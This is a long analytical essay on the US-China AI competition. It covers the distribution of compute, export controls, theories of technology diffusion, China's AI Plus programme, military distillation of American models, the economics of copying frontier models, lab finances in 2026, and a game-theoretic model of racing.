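Since 2022, 72% of the world's new AI computing power has gone to the United States and about 10% to China, including the chips China makes itself. Epoch AI worked out these shares mainly from customs records, which is possible because companies in Taiwan package nearly all advanced AI chips. 何 (2026) reports in *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成 加速拉大與中國差距* that the American share was 78% in the first half of 2026. China got 18% of the chips by number, but they were weaker.

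Other estimates of China's share are higher. Epoch AI estimated in an earlier study that China had 15% of the computing power in large AI clusters in May 2025, while the United States had about three quarters. Wu Hequan, a member of the Chinese Academy of Engineering, said in September 2026 that China had 21% of global computing capacity and the United States 46%. Wu's figures probably include ordinary servers, which are of little use for training frontier models.

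Epoch's 10% fits the other evidence. Stanford HAI puts the world total at 17.1 million H100-equivalents, and 2 million would be about 12% of that. But the location of chips doesn't show who uses them. The 10% leaves out the computing power Chinese companies rent abroad, and much of the American share serves customers in other countries. Five American companies, Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle, owned 71% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI.

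### Do the controls slow China down or make it self-reliant?

Supporters of export controls can cite Chinese developers. Liang Wenfeng, the founder of DeepSeek, said in 2024 that the company's problem was the ban on advanced chips and had never been money. Moonshot's pause on new subscriptions in July 2026 also points to a shortage. Ahmed names the controls and the American crackdown on distillation among the reasons Chinese models may now fall up to nine months behind.

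The controls may be working even though, as sceptics point out, China's lag did not grow between 2023 and early 2026, despite more than three years of controls. In the model of Pilz and colleagues, a latecomer with a constant fraction of the leader's computing power has a constant lag, so we would see a stable lag if the controls were holding China's share down. To judge their effect, we need to compare the actual lag with what it would have been without them.

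The lag formula gives a rough answer. Emberson finds in *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months* that the world's AI computing power has grown 3.3-fold a year. If algorithms also improve 2.8-fold a year, the two together make k about 9.3. R here is the ratio of American to Chinese computing power, not budgets.

| American computing power for each unit of Chinese | Lag |
|---|---|
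| 2, a guess at what free trade in chips might have led to | 3.7 months |
| 7.2, Epoch's figures since 2022 | 10.6 months |
| 25, if each side had only Nvidia's or Huawei's output | 17 months |

These numbers are based on the assumption that both sides know the same algorithms and put the same share of their chips into their best model. China's actual lag has mostly been four to eight months, shorter than the 10.6 months in the middle row. Distillation, rented chips or more careful engineering could each explain some of the difference. Google and Meta had far more chips than Moonshot, but neither was ahead of it in August 2026, which is another reason not to take the formula too literally.

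Still, the table shows that chip controls have a limited effect on the lag. The lag depends on the logarithm of the ratio, so cutting China's relative supply by more than two-thirds, from the middle row to the last, adds less than seven months. But the number of copies a country can run is proportional to its computing power, so a country with 25 times less can run 25 times fewer copies of the same model.

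Jensen Huang, who ran Nvidia until November 2026, argued for years that the controls would hand a huge market to Chinese competitors. In April, he called conceding that market "a disservice to our country" (Technopolis News, *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit*, 2026). Nvidia stood to earn billions from the sales, but part of his prediction has come true. James describes Chinese chips taking over China's market before the H200 arrived. Parekh (2026), in *AI: China’s Growing US Tech Eclipse*, cites New York Times reporting that Huawei, which Trump tried to cripple in his first term, is now central to China's AI plans. Every laboratory that rewrites its software for Huawei's chips makes them easier for the next laboratory to use.

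The shortage may also have improved Chinese engineering. Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races* argues that limited resources and government policy have pushed Chinese developers towards kinds of progress other than building the largest possible models. DeepSeek's methods for saving memory and computing are examples.

But China wanted to be self-reliant before the controls, and had made domestic chips a goal in its *Made in China 2025* plan of 2015. When Washington offered H200s in 2026, Beijing turned most of them away. If there really were 600,000 in Hong Kong, importing them would have added around 30% to the computing power China had at the end of 2025. A government that refuses chips of this quality during a shortage would probably support Huawei whatever the US did, so lifting the controls now would give China more computing power without ending its chip programme.

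The controls seem to have both effects. They limit China's computing power now, and give Chinese chipmakers guaranteed customers while those companies improve. How soon the second effect outweighs the first depends largely on manufacturing equipment. Reuters reported in December 2025 that a laboratory in Shenzhen had built a prototype chipmaking machine that uses extreme ultraviolet light. It had not yet made a working chip. The government wanted one by 2028, but people close to the project thought 2030 was more realistic.

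## Does an equal model give a country equal power?

Two countries with the same model can get very different amounts of power from it, because each has to do most of the work of adopting it on its own.

It is not clear which country this favours. China's government pushes adoption harder, while the United States has far more computing power and, by one measure, a larger share of its people use AI. For some tasks, such as finding software flaws, wide use of a slightly weaker model may also be a poor substitute for having the best one.

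### Jeffrey Ding's diffusion theory

Economists call a technology general-purpose if it keeps improving, has uses in most industries and makes other inventions more useful. Electricity is the usual example. In *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024), Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University, argues that countries rise by spreading such technologies through their economies faster than their rivals do, regardless of who invented the technologies. The older "leading sector" theory holds that a country rises by dominating the newest and fastest-growing industries.

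Ding argues that a country most needs a system that trains large numbers of ordinary engineers. Mechanics' institutes did this with night lectures during the First Industrial Revolution, and computer science degrees did it in the computer age.

His test case is Japan, whose companies dominated consumer electronics in the 1980s. According to the leading-sector theory, Japan should therefore have overtaken the United States. But computers spread more widely and quickly through American companies, especially in services, and American productivity boomed in the 1990s while Japan stagnated.

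*Jeffrey Ding's Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (Drezner, Wei and colleagues, 2025) contains several objections to Ding's book and his replies. David Kang thinks Japan was too small to overtake the United States because it had about a third as many people. China has four times as many people as the United States, so it needs only a quarter of the American income per head to have an equally large economy.

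Ding answers that Japan had about half the American population, and that in the early 1990s its income per head reached 85% of the American level and its total output 71%. The population figure is right, but the other two must come from different measures, because with half the people and 85% of the income per head, Japan's economy would have been a little over 40% as large as America's. Kang therefore has a point, and computers may explain less of Japan's failure than Ding suggests.

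Daniel Drezner makes the more fundamental objection that the theory works only in hindsight, because nobody can tell in advance which technologies will become general-purpose, and because the benefits take decades to appear. Ding replies that researchers can already estimate how general a technology is, for example by counting the fields in which patents mention it. Few people now doubt that AI has uses across the economy, so for AI the delay is the bigger problem. If the theory is right, a country's lead in adoption in 2026 may not affect its power until the 2040s.

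AI also might not follow this pattern. Xinyue Wei and Etel Solingen ask whether AI, unlike earlier technologies, could drive its own spread because it replaces workers. A model that can rewrite a company's software does some of the work of the engineers who are central to Ding's theory. The country with the best models might then also adopt them fastest.

Ding thinks the United States is better placed than China. In his Senate testimony, *National security and economic competitiveness implications of AI* (2023), he judged China "far from being a science and technology superpower" when its ability to spread technology is considered. An essay in China Leadership Monitor attributes an "AI implementation gap" in China to limited adoption of earlier digital technologies, regulatory obstacles and a shortage of skilled AI workers.

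### Horowitz on armed forces

Michael Horowitz, whom Gilli and Gilli criticised for treating weapons as too easy to copy, has a similar theory about armed forces, which he calls adoption-capacity theory. In *The Diffusion of Military Power* (2010), he argues that adopting a military innovation takes both the money to buy or build it and an organisation able to change how it recruits, trains and fights.

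Innovations differ in how much money and organisational change they require. Nuclear weapons cost a great deal, but a country can add them without changing how most of its soldiers work. Suicide bombing is cheap but requires a group to reorganise around it, and the Provisional IRA, which had its own established methods, never took it up. Aircraft carriers require both money and reorganisation. Britain completed the first carrier with a full-length flight deck in 1918, but its navy long treated aircraft mainly as support for its battleships. Japan and the United States went further in learning to mass carriers for attack.

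Copying affects only the first of Horowitz's two requirements. An army that can download a good model for free needs less money, but how much it gains depends on its ability to reorganise.

This does not clearly favour either country. China's forces have not fought a major war since 1979, so they have had little chance to learn what works in combat, and American officers think China drew the wrong lessons from American stealth aircraft. But successful armed forces can be slow to change, as the British navy was with aircraft carriers. The United States has more invested in its present way of fighting than any other country.

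### AI Plus

AI Plus is China's main programme for spreading AI. China's cabinet set out detailed plans in August 2025, and eight ministries followed in December with manufacturing goals that specify individual production steps in industries from shipbuilding to textiles. The programme aims for 70% adoption across key sectors by 2027 and 90% by 2030, according to CNAS's *The Political Limits of China’s AI Diffusion Ambitions* (2026).

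Such targets are easier to announce than to check. In the discussion of Ding's book, the historian Victor Seow asks whose measures are used to judge whether adoption has succeeded, and notes that people tend to overstate how well technical systems work. A factory could report that it has adopted AI whether it has rebuilt its production line around it or only given its managers a chatbot.

In an April 2026 working paper, Hao Chen and Meg Rithmire call China's strategy "diffusion-forward". According to the Harvard Business School AI Institute's *The AI Race Goes Global*, they argue that Americans mostly treat AI as a tool for office work and a path to artificial general intelligence (AI that matches people at nearly all mental work). China's government, they say, treats AI as an input to production, like electricity, and wants it used in the industries where the country is already strong.

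The Chinese government acts as an "investor-state", buying shares in companies through more than 2,000 public funds, while local officials turn national targets into local ones. Chen and Rithmire's main example is UBTECH, a robot maker from Shenzhen. The city of Liuzhou invested 200 million yuan (about $28 million) in the company to bring its robots into the local car industry. UBTECH's plant there reportedly made its first Walker S2 humanoid robot in June 2025 and its thousandth that December.

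These numbers show that China can build robots quickly, but not that the robots are useful. In Rajawali Foundation Institute for Asia's *Q&A with Hao Chen*, Chen says that robot hands still lack human dexterity and that models trained on text are not enough for a robot that has to judge distances and avoid moving objects. In 2024, China had more than five times as many factory robots as the United States, about 2.03 million against 394,000, but only about a quarter more per person. Many factory robots also repeat fixed movements without any modern AI.

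Disputes over jobs may also hinder the programme. CNAS describes a 2025 case in which a Beijing company replaced an employee named Liu with an automated system. The court ruled that this was not a valid reason for dismissal, and that the company first had to try retraining, another post or a new contract.

Chen expects less resistance from local officials. The cities that lead in AI depend on migrant workers, most of whom are not registered as residents there, so officials have no formal responsibility for them if they lose their jobs. If both accounts are right, China may automate its factories faster than its offices, even though current AI is better at office work.

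### Which country uses AI more?

Survey results differ on which country uses AI more, largely because the surveys measure different things. CSIS's *Hedged Bets on the U.S.-China AI Race* compares three of them.

| Study | What it measured | China | United States |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAS and Coleman Parkes, July 2024 | Organisations that use generative AI, according to their decision-makers | 83% | 65% |
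| McKinsey, March 2025 | People in business who regularly use AI for work | 56% (Greater China) | 57% (North America) |
| Microsoft, November 2025 | Working-age people who use AI | 15.4% | 26.3% |

The first study puts China ahead in AI use, but it counts an organisation as a user even if only one department has tried a chatbot. It also found that American organisations were slightly ahead in fully implementing AI.

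McKinsey's totals seem to combine people who use AI only for work with people who also use it privately. In Greater China, 25% use it only for work and 31% use it for both, compared with 15% and 42% in North America. These figures don't support CSIS's conclusion that people in Greater China use AI more outside business.

Microsoft estimated AI use from anonymous data collected by its own software, rather than a survey, and corrected for differences between countries in the devices people own. This method could easily miss people in China who use Chinese apps on their phones. Even so, CSIS calculates that Microsoft's percentages amount to 150 million users in China and 58 million in the US.

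A country can lead in building AI without leading in its use. By early 2026, Microsoft's figure for AI use in the United States had risen to 31.3%. That ranked the country 21st of 147, far behind the United Arab Emirates at 70.1%, according to Georgetown Law's *The Need for Consumer-Focused Domestic AI Diffusion*.

None of these studies measures how much work AI does, the factor that matters most for Ding's theory. An employee who asks a chatbot for a recipe and a company that lets AI handle its customer service may each count as one user. Two of the three studies also came out before China published its detailed AI Plus plans.

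Other evidence suggests that each country has some advantages. CSIS notes that Chinese companies use cloud computing less, which makes new software harder to roll out. They also have fewer chips, so they might not be able to run AI if they all adopted it at once. In *Competing AI strategies for the US and China*, Chan (2026) told Congress that Alibaba planned to invest $53 billion in AI over three years, while four American companies planned to spend $650 billion in 2026 alone. But Chan also said that Chinese makers of electric cars, phones and batteries already have supply chains that robot makers can use.

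Some AI adoption in the United States depends on Chinese models. Airbnb's customer service relies heavily on Alibaba's Qwen, which Airbnb's chief executive called fast and cheap. If Alibaba had kept Qwen closed, Airbnb would presumably have used something else, but it might have paid more.

### American models in Chinese military research

In July 2026, Reuters published *Chinese military researchers tap US AI models to train defense systems* (Baptista, 2026), the broadest public review so far of how Chinese military researchers use American models. It covers more than 80 academic papers and patents. Sunny Cheung of the Jamestown Foundation, an American research organisation, had analysed over 60 of them, and Reuters checked these and found about two dozen more.

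Most of the examples involve distillation.

| Researchers | Teacher model | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Unit 96941 of the Chinese military | OpenAI's GPT-3.5 | Summarising military computer code |
| North University of China, which has ties to the arms industry | Anthropic's Claude 3 Haiku | Sorting social media posts for monitoring and moderation |
| National University of Defense Technology | An image-processing model | Navigation and targeting on drones |
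| Academy of Military Sciences | A target-recognition model | Simulated operations with drones, ships and submarines |

In the first case, Unit 96941 wanted a distilled model because it could not send secret code to an American company. It used GPT-3.5 to summarize code and trained a Chinese model on the summaries. That model could run entirely inside military networks. *Chinese Research Details Distillation for Military Use* (Cheung, 2026) reports that the researchers found no significant difference in accuracy, completeness or concision between the two models' summaries.

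The last two cases are weaker evidence of copying from America. Reuters does not say that the teacher models were American, and shrinking an image model to fit on a drone is ordinary engineering that export controls on language models would not prevent.

The American models were also old. OpenAI released GPT-3.5 in 2022, and Anthropic released Claude 3 Haiku, its smallest model at the time, in March 2024. Cheung explains that Chinese journals take one to two years to publish, so the papers describe work with models from 2023 and 2024, and Chinese researchers can do at least as much now. This warning is fair, but we can't use it to estimate how much more they can do.

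Researchers can also publish a paper about a weapon long before anyone can use it. They publish to advance their careers, and many prototypes never leave the laboratory. Recorded Future (2025), a security company, found Chinese military patents for using generative AI to process satellite images and write intelligence reports, but a patent can describe a system nobody has built.

Tenders are somewhat better evidence because they show that someone in the armed forces wants to buy a system. Taipei Times (2025) carried an earlier Reuters report on Jamestown research into how China's military and police use DeepSeek. Reuters could not verify all the tenders Jamestown had seen, and a tender does not show whether the system arrived or worked.

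Cheung concludes that distillation's role in Chinese AI is important but "not decisive". Some of the paper's references seem to be swapped, however, which makes it harder to check. For example, the note for the Claude study cites an article about attacks on AI in military command systems.

Chinese military researchers also worry about models being copied. In January 2026, a group at the Army Engineering University published defences against an attack that reconstructs a model's abilities without access to its weights, according to MyJoyOnline's longer version of the Reuters article. They propose masking information that a model's answers reveal, much as American developers hide their models' reasoning.

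### When is second best good enough?

For most work, a slightly weaker model that many people use is worth more than the best model that few people use. Suppose one country's model can do 70% of office tasks, but only a quarter of the country's companies use it. Another country's model can do 60%, and half of the companies there use it. AI then does 17.5% of the office work in the first country and 30% in the second. Even if the first country's model could do every task, the country would still be behind, at 25%, until more companies adopted it.

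Wide use can also improve the models. Luong (2026) argues in *Two Loops* that China's cheap open models attract users, whose changes and feedback make the models better and attract more users. An essay in American Affairs warns Americans that China's government may sincerely have a different idea of what the competition is about, rather than merely settling for less than the frontier. It is hard to tell which explanation is right, because a government short of chips would have reason to prefer applications anyway.

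Many military tasks also tolerate a weaker model. A drone that has lost contact with its base can run only a model that fits on its own chips, which rules out a frontier model with trillions of weights. Unit 96941 got acceptable summaries from a model distilled from GPT-3.5, which was itself far from the frontier when the paper came out. Trevor Koverko, co-founder of the data company Sapien, told Reuters that distillation transfers selected abilities into a cheaper system under local control, but doesn't make its owner independent of frontier AI. For a narrow military task, those abilities may be all the owner wants.

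#### Finding flaws in software

On some tasks, however, only the country with the best model gains, even if its lead is fairly small, because each side benefits only from what the other has missed. Suppose the leader's model finds 100 flaws in a program that both countries use, and the follower's model finds 80 of the same 100. If each country repairs the flaws it knows about in its own systems, the leader can still attack through the 20 that the follower missed, while the follower has none left to use.

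The gap between Chinese and American models in such work was unusually wide in July 2026, when Kimi K3 could not write a full exploit for any of the browser flaws that the best American models exploited about half the time. While such a gap lasts, using the weaker model widely does little to close it, because a million copies of a model that cannot find a certain kind of flaw may still not find it.

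But the example overstates the leader's safety, because two models rarely find exactly the same flaws. If the leader missed 10 of the 80 flaws the follower found, the follower has 10 openings and the leader has 30.

If the leader reports a flaw to the company that makes the program, the company sends the repair to customers everywhere, including those in the rival country, so the repair is close to a public good. To keep its 20 openings, the leader would have to tell nobody about the flaws, which usually means leaving its own companies exposed until the follower's next model finds the same flaws.

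Defending a whole country also depends more on how many organisations use a good model and install security updates than on having the best model. A hospital that has not installed last year's updates is vulnerable to attackers using last year's models, however good its country's newest model is. The best model therefore gives the largest advantage in secret attacks on well-defended targets.

#### Breakthroughs at the frontier

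Better models can also change which technologies are available to adopt. Chen, whose paper argues for diffusion, calls frontier breakthroughs "arguably the most important upstream variable". For example, a model that understood the physical world could solve many of the problems that limit today's humanoid robots.

If an American company built such a model, China might still gain more from it. China has the robot makers and the factories to put the robots in, and judging by the record since 2023, it would have a comparable model within a year. The American company could delay that by keeping the model to itself, but it would then have to find or build enough robots to use it.

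## Who pays for the frontier if rivals can copy it?

Customers pay for part of frontier AI development, and investors pay for the rest. In the third quarter of 2026, Anthropic nearly covered its costs from sales, while OpenAI spent more than twice what it earned. Chinese copying has probably cost both companies some revenue, but it can't explain why Anthropic came so much closer to covering its costs.

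### Arrow on invention

Markets supply too little of a public good because people can use it without paying. Suppose ten companies would each gain $1 billion from a discovery that costs $5 billion and that anyone can use once it exists. Together they would gain $10 billion, twice the cost, but no company will spend $5 billion alone to gain $1 billion. Each would rather let the others pay, which economists call free-riding.

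Arrow (1962), in *Economic Welfare and the Allocation of Resources for Invention*, predicted that free markets would invest too little in research because research is risky, the inventor can keep only part of the benefit, and an invention costs the same however many people use it. He expected the shortfall to be largest in basic research.

He also saw a problem with the obvious remedy, because the more of an invention's value the inventor keeps, the less other people use it, even though their use would cost nothing. A developer that locks up a model completely has a strong reason to build it, but the world benefits less from it.

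### How inventors get paid anyway

Inventors can earn money from things that others will eventually copy. They can sell the invention before the copies arrive, own something else that buyers need, or replace the invention with a better one.

The second of these comes from the economist David Teece. In the early 1970s, the British company EMI, better known for its records, developed the CT scanner, which combines X-ray images into a picture of a slice of the body. Teece's paper *Capturing Value from Technological Innovation* treats this as a classic case of an inventor losing out. EMI lost its lead in the American market within about six years and left the business soon afterwards. Hospitals that bought a scanner also needed training and repairs, which General Electric was much better at providing.

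Teece (1986) argues in *Profiting From Technological Innovation* that when imitation is easy, the inventor may lose the profits to the owners of complementary assets, the other things needed to sell the invention. In AI, these assets include data centres, sales staff and software that customers have already built into their work.

Luis Garicano and Jesús Saa-Requejo draw a different lesson from EMI. In *Three theses on AI value capture*, they say the company needed rescuing by 1980 because it had spent everything it earned from the scanner on staying ahead. On Teece's view, an AI developer with enough servers and loyal customers can survive being copied, but if Garicano and Saa-Requejo are right, constant upgrades may cost it as much as its lead brings in.

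### A break-even example

In a hypothetical example, a developer spends $5 billion on a model that earns $1 billion a month, after running costs, until a rival copies it. If the copy wipes out those earnings, the developer needs a lead of at least five months to break even.

More generally, let C be the cost of the model, m its monthly earnings before the copy arrives, and r its monthly earnings afterwards. If the copy arrives after L months and the developer replaces the model after U months, then

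profit = m × L + r × (U − L) − C, as long as U is at least L.

| Case (m = $1 billion) | L, months | r, $ billion | U, months | C, $ billion | Profit, $ billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Break-even | 5 | 0 | 12 | 5 | 0 |
| Shorter lag | 4 | 0 | 12 | 5 | −1 |
| Shorter lag, but some customers stay | 4 | 0.2 | 12 | 5 | +0.6 |
| The same, with cheaper copies | 4 | 0.05 | 12 | 5 | −0.6 |
| Upgrade every four months at full cost | 4 | – | 4 | 5 | −1 |
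| Upgrade every four months at lower cost | 4 | – | 4 | 3 | +1 |

In the third row, complementary assets let the developer keep a fifth of its earnings after the copy arrives, which is enough to turn a loss into a small profit. If copying is cheaper, the copier can charge less and the developer loses money again.

The cost of copying also determines whether copying is worthwhile. Suppose the copier can earn $0.2 billion a month for the remaining eight months, or $1.6 billion in total. If copying costs 65% as much as the $5 billion original, the average in Mansfield's survey of American industry, the copier would spend $3.25 billion and lose money. If it costs 5 to 10%, as Representative Pat Harrigan alleges of China, the copier would spend at most $0.5 billion and make a profit of at least $1.1 billion.

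If a developer releases an upgrade every four months, the copy always competes with a newer model. But the developer then has only four months to recover each model's cost, so the strategy works only if an upgrade costs less than $4 billion. Garicano and Saa-Requejo cite an Epoch AI estimate that the cost of training a frontier model has risen about 2.4-fold a year since 2016. At that rate, next year's model would cost $12 billion, and a developer with a five-month lead would have to earn $2.4 billion a month to break even.

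### What Anthropic and OpenAI earned in 2026

Anthropic's revenue has risen much faster than that. The company took in $17 billion between July and September 2026, 12 times as much as a year earlier, according to *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026). OpenAI took in $10 billion in the same quarter, according to *OpenAI expects $45bn cash burn, says ‘enterprise run rate doubled’* (Dina, 2026).

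| July to September 2026 | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $17 billion | $10 billion |
| Operating loss, including pay in shares | $0.6 billion | $13.5 billion |
| Loss for each dollar of revenue | 3 cents | $1.35 |

Anthropic had made an operating profit of almost $1 billion the previous quarter. It blamed the new loss mainly on computing power rented at short notice, and also on $2 billion of charges for matching employees' donations to charity. Excluding those charges and pay in shares, it made about 15 cents on each dollar of revenue. Pay in shares is a real cost, but Anthropic's operating expenses also include research on future models, so customers were paying for nearly all of its work at the frontier.

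*Anthropic posts $17B quarterly revenue but losses continue in fresh IPO filing* (Associated Press, 2026) reports a much larger net loss of $104 billion for the first nine months of the year, but $94 billion of that was an accounting adjustment linked to Anthropic's financing. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that the company took in $3.9 billion more cash than it spent in the first half of the year.

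OpenAI lost $21 billion in 2025 on revenue of $13 billion, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI made $13 billion in 2025 and lost $21 billion doing it* (2026). Dina reports that the company expects to use up $45 billion of cash in 2026, about 80% more than it had forecast, and another $40 billion in 2027, even if revenue triples to $105 billion as planned.

Copying is probably not the main problem, because OpenAI's and Anthropic's finances differ even though they sell similar models and Chinese developers can copy either. OpenAI has relied more on consumers, many of whom use ChatGPT for free, while Anthropic sells mostly to businesses.

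Investors see the difference too. Anthropic raised more than $100 billion when it sold shares to the public in November, at a valuation of $1.5 trillion, while OpenAI was still struggling in early December to raise $20 billion. Both have promised to spend far more than they earn. Anthropic has committed $895 billion, mostly for computing, with $70 billion due within a year. OpenAI has committed $750 billion through 2030, according to Radar Digital's *OpenAI expects to burn US$ 45 billion in cash in 2026* (2026).

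### Price pressure from Chinese models

Garicano and Saa-Requejo argue that open-weight models limit what American developers can charge, because customers can switch if prices rise too far. In the spring of 2026, the open-weight MiniMax M2.5 cost $1.15 per million output tokens and Claude Opus 4.6 cost $25. The limit can't have been very low if customers were willing to pay about 22 times as much for Claude.

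Prices per token can mislead because some models use more tokens than others to do the same job. In Artificial Analysis's tests in July, the average task cost $2.75 with Anthropic's Fable, $0.95 with Kimi K3 and $0.04 with DeepSeek's best model, according to The Economist's *AI labs in the US are under threat from cheap Chinese rivals*.

Many customers chose the cheaper Chinese models. In May, customers on the OpenRouter marketplace used models from the top American and top Chinese developers about equally. In June, use of the Chinese models tripled, raising their share of the combined total to about 64%, but use of the American models also grew by two-thirds.

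Anthropic's accounts show a modest effect. Price cuts and discounts reduced its revenue growth between the second and third quarters by about $600 million, to $5.4 billion. Chinese developers can't be responsible for all of that reduction, because American developers were cutting prices too. Mowshowitz blames Anthropic's slower growth partly on customers' dislike of several recent Claude models and on a strong competitor from OpenAI.

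The price gap can also close from the other side, as it did in November with OpenAI's cheap GPT-6.2 Sol.

#### How easily can customers switch?

Garicano and Saa-Requejo say that a company can change its AI supplier by changing a setting. PitchBook's *Anthropic* (2026), written for investors, takes nearly the opposite view. It estimates that half the value of a lead on benchmarks disappears in six to 12 months, but argues that Anthropic's programming tool, Claude Code, is so deeply embedded in customers' software testing and compliance systems that a better model alone won't make them switch.

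Both descriptions fit some customers. OpenRouter's users switch easily, while a bank that has spent a year getting legal approval for a tool does not. But after the American government restricted Fable, nobody could use it for three weeks in June, which gave even loyal customers a reason to have a second supplier. The Economist reports that many companies began experimenting with open-weight models as a result.

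### The finances of Moonshot, Z.ai and DeepSeek

A developer that publishes its weights gives up its lead time on the first day. L in the break-even formula is then zero, so the developer depends entirely on r, the earnings it keeps after everyone has a copy. In July, DeepSeek charged $0.28 per million tokens for its small V4 Flash model, while the cheapest other host charged $0.18.

Those earnings have been small. 李 reported in *Kimi估值升至315亿美元 ARR突破3亿美元 API收入增长400%* (2026) that Moonshot's annual revenue rate passed $300 million in mid-June, with more than 70% from API sales. That figure predates Kimi K3, but it is less than half a per cent of Anthropic's annual rate in the following quarter. If a frontier open-weight model costs around $200 million to train, one training run would take eight months of Moonshot's revenue, before paying for servers or staff.

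Investors make up the difference. Moonshot set out to raise $1 billion to $2 billion in July and got $3.5 billion, at a valuation of $35 billion, according to ChinaTechNews.com's *China’s Moonshot AI passes funding goal to hit $45.2 billion valuation* (2026), which gives the valuation in Singapore dollars in its headline. The valuation is over 100 times the annual revenue reported in June, while Anthropic's shares trade at about 20 times its annual rate of revenue. Moonshot's investors are betting on income it does not yet have, "even as open-weight AI loses money" (Dina, *Moonshot chases $50bn valuation with a double raise*, 2026).

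Z.ai sold shares in Hong Kong in January 2026. For 2024, it had reported revenue of 312 million yuan (about $43 million) and a loss of almost 3 billion yuan. By June, investors valued it at $80 billion, according to *Moonshot AI seeks $30bn valuation, 7x jump in six months* (Dina, 2026).

DeepSeek began differently, with money from Liang Wenfeng's hedge fund. It has published few figures, but in March 2025 it said that a day of running its models cost $87,072 in chip rental and would bring in $562,027 if every user paid full price. Actual revenue was much lower because many people used the models for free. The figures also leave out the costs of research and training, which copying makes hard to recover. By June 2026, DeepSeek too was looking for outside investors, at a valuation of $59 billion.

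### Will copying starve frontier research?

American developers argue that copying could hurt their business. *The China Clause* (Zhou, 2026) reports that Anthropic, before selling shares, told investors that distillation might make its models less distinctive and help competitors launch cheaper products. Companies list every serious risk they can think of when they make such disclosures, so the warning does not show how much damage distillation has done.

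In a post quoted in Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called open models without dangerous capabilities "a public good". Anthropic used the same post to ask for an end to industrial-scale distillation. These positions are compatible because a developer that distils Claude reduces Anthropic's income, whereas one that publishes its own work gives up income of its own.

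Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta, Google, OpenAI and dozens of other companies signed a letter that month defending open weights. According to Willison, they also defended distillation as a widely used technique that has long driven innovation, and asked policymakers not to confuse it with misappropriation. Each side has something to gain. Nvidia sells chips to anyone who trains a model. Critics in Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026) point out that developers of closed models benefit if regulators scrutinize open ones more closely.

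So far, investment has kept rising. Garicano and Saa-Requejo put private American investment in AI at $286 billion in 2025 and expect three times as much in 2026, even though Chinese models have mostly stayed within four to eight months of the frontier. Competition has also made AI cheaper. Anthropic's customers kept the $600 million that the company lost to price cuts and discounts.

Growth in investment doesn't refute Arrow, who compared actual investment with an ideal amount. But companies may also be investing too much. Partha Dasgupta and Joseph Stiglitz showed in 1980 that competing companies can overspend on research by duplicating each other's work, and several American laboratories are now training very similar models at enormous cost.

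Much of the funding may also depend on investors hoping that copying will stop mattering. Mowshowitz reads Anthropic's core plan as getting AI to improve AI, and says the company expects to lose to its rivals if the plan fails. Investors who believe in this plan may accept poor returns on a five-month lead now because they expect a much longer lead later. If they stopped believing in it, the funding could quickly disappear, and copying would then do more damage than it does today.

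Developers are more likely to respond to copying by hiding their work than by giving it up. Google DeepMind has delayed papers, and both OpenAI and Anthropic are considering keeping their best models internal, though mainly for safety reasons. If copying leads developers to hide more, companies would still do the research but fewer people would benefit from it, which is the other problem Arrow described.

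### If the leader stops

A latecomer that relies on copying needs the leader to keep developing better models. Anthropic observed MiniMax switching quickly to the newest Claude model, which suggests that copiers value upgrades highly.

If American developers ran out of money and stopped, a pure copier would catch up quickly at first, then have almost nothing left to copy. In the Nelson-Phelps model with Φ = 1, a follower that started at 50% of the leader's level would reach 82% after one year and 93% after two. If the leader instead carried on in secret, the copier would approach the level of the last public model while the frontier moved further ahead.

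Chinese developers do a lot of their own research, so they would keep making progress in either case. But they would have to pay for more of the failed experiments that American companies now pay for, and Moonshot's revenue was running at only $300 million a year in June. Most of the extra money would have to come from investors, larger companies such as Alibaba, or the Chinese government.

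## Does fast copying make racing pointless, or more urgent?

Fast copying makes racing less attractive if a lead of a few months is worth only a few months of extra income, but more urgent if a country could use those months to gain something its rival can't take back later. So people who agree on how quickly China can copy American models may still disagree about whether the United States should race.

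Racing here means spending heavily to reach the next level of capability first. A country can race under strict safety rules or under none, although politicians often treat whether to race and how strictly to regulate safety as a single decision.

### A two-country game

A simple game with illustrative numbers shows why the length of the lead matters. Two countries each decide whether to race, and racing subtracts 6 points from a country's payoff. If at least one races, both gain 10 points, because a country that held back can copy the result. A country that races alone also gets a lead of L months, and each month adds 1 point to its payoff and subtracts 1 from its rival's. If neither races, both get 0.

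If both race, each gets 10 − 6 = 4. A lone racer gets 4 + L, and its rival gets 10 − L.

Racing is always better when the rival holds back, because 4 + L is more than 0, but when the rival races, the best reply depends on the lead.

| Lead of a lone racer | Hold back and copy | Race as well | Best reply to a racing rival |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 months | 8 | 4 | Hold back |
| 6 months | 4 | 4 | Either |
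| 8 months | 2 | 4 | Race |

With a two-month lead, each country hopes the other will race, since the copier gets 8 and the racer only 6. This resembles what game theorists call the volunteer's dilemma, in which somebody has to do a job that everyone would rather leave to someone else. If the two countries choose at the same time and neither has a reason to give way, each races with probability (4 + L)/10, or 60%. There is then a 16% chance that neither races and a 36% chance that both do, duplicating the work.

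With an eight-month lead, both countries race. Together they spend 12 on something that one of them could have developed for 6. If they shared the cost of a single project, each would pay 3 and get 7.

Such a project would be hard to hold together. If L is less than 3, a partner does better by refusing to pay and copying the result, which gives it 8 when L is 2. If L is more than 3, it does better by breaking away and racing alone, which gives it 12 when L is 8. Either move works only if the other country doesn't respond in time.

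Chinese models have mostly been four to eight months behind, but those figures can't be used as L in the game because China has been racing too. A country that only copied would probably be further behind.

### Abiri on short leads

In *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025), Gilad Abiri, who teaches law at Peking University, argues against the belief that a country should put off safety rules until it has won the AI race. Abiri says this policy depends on three assumptions: the winner's lead will last, the rules would slow developers down enough to matter, and being first adds more security than careless deployment takes away.

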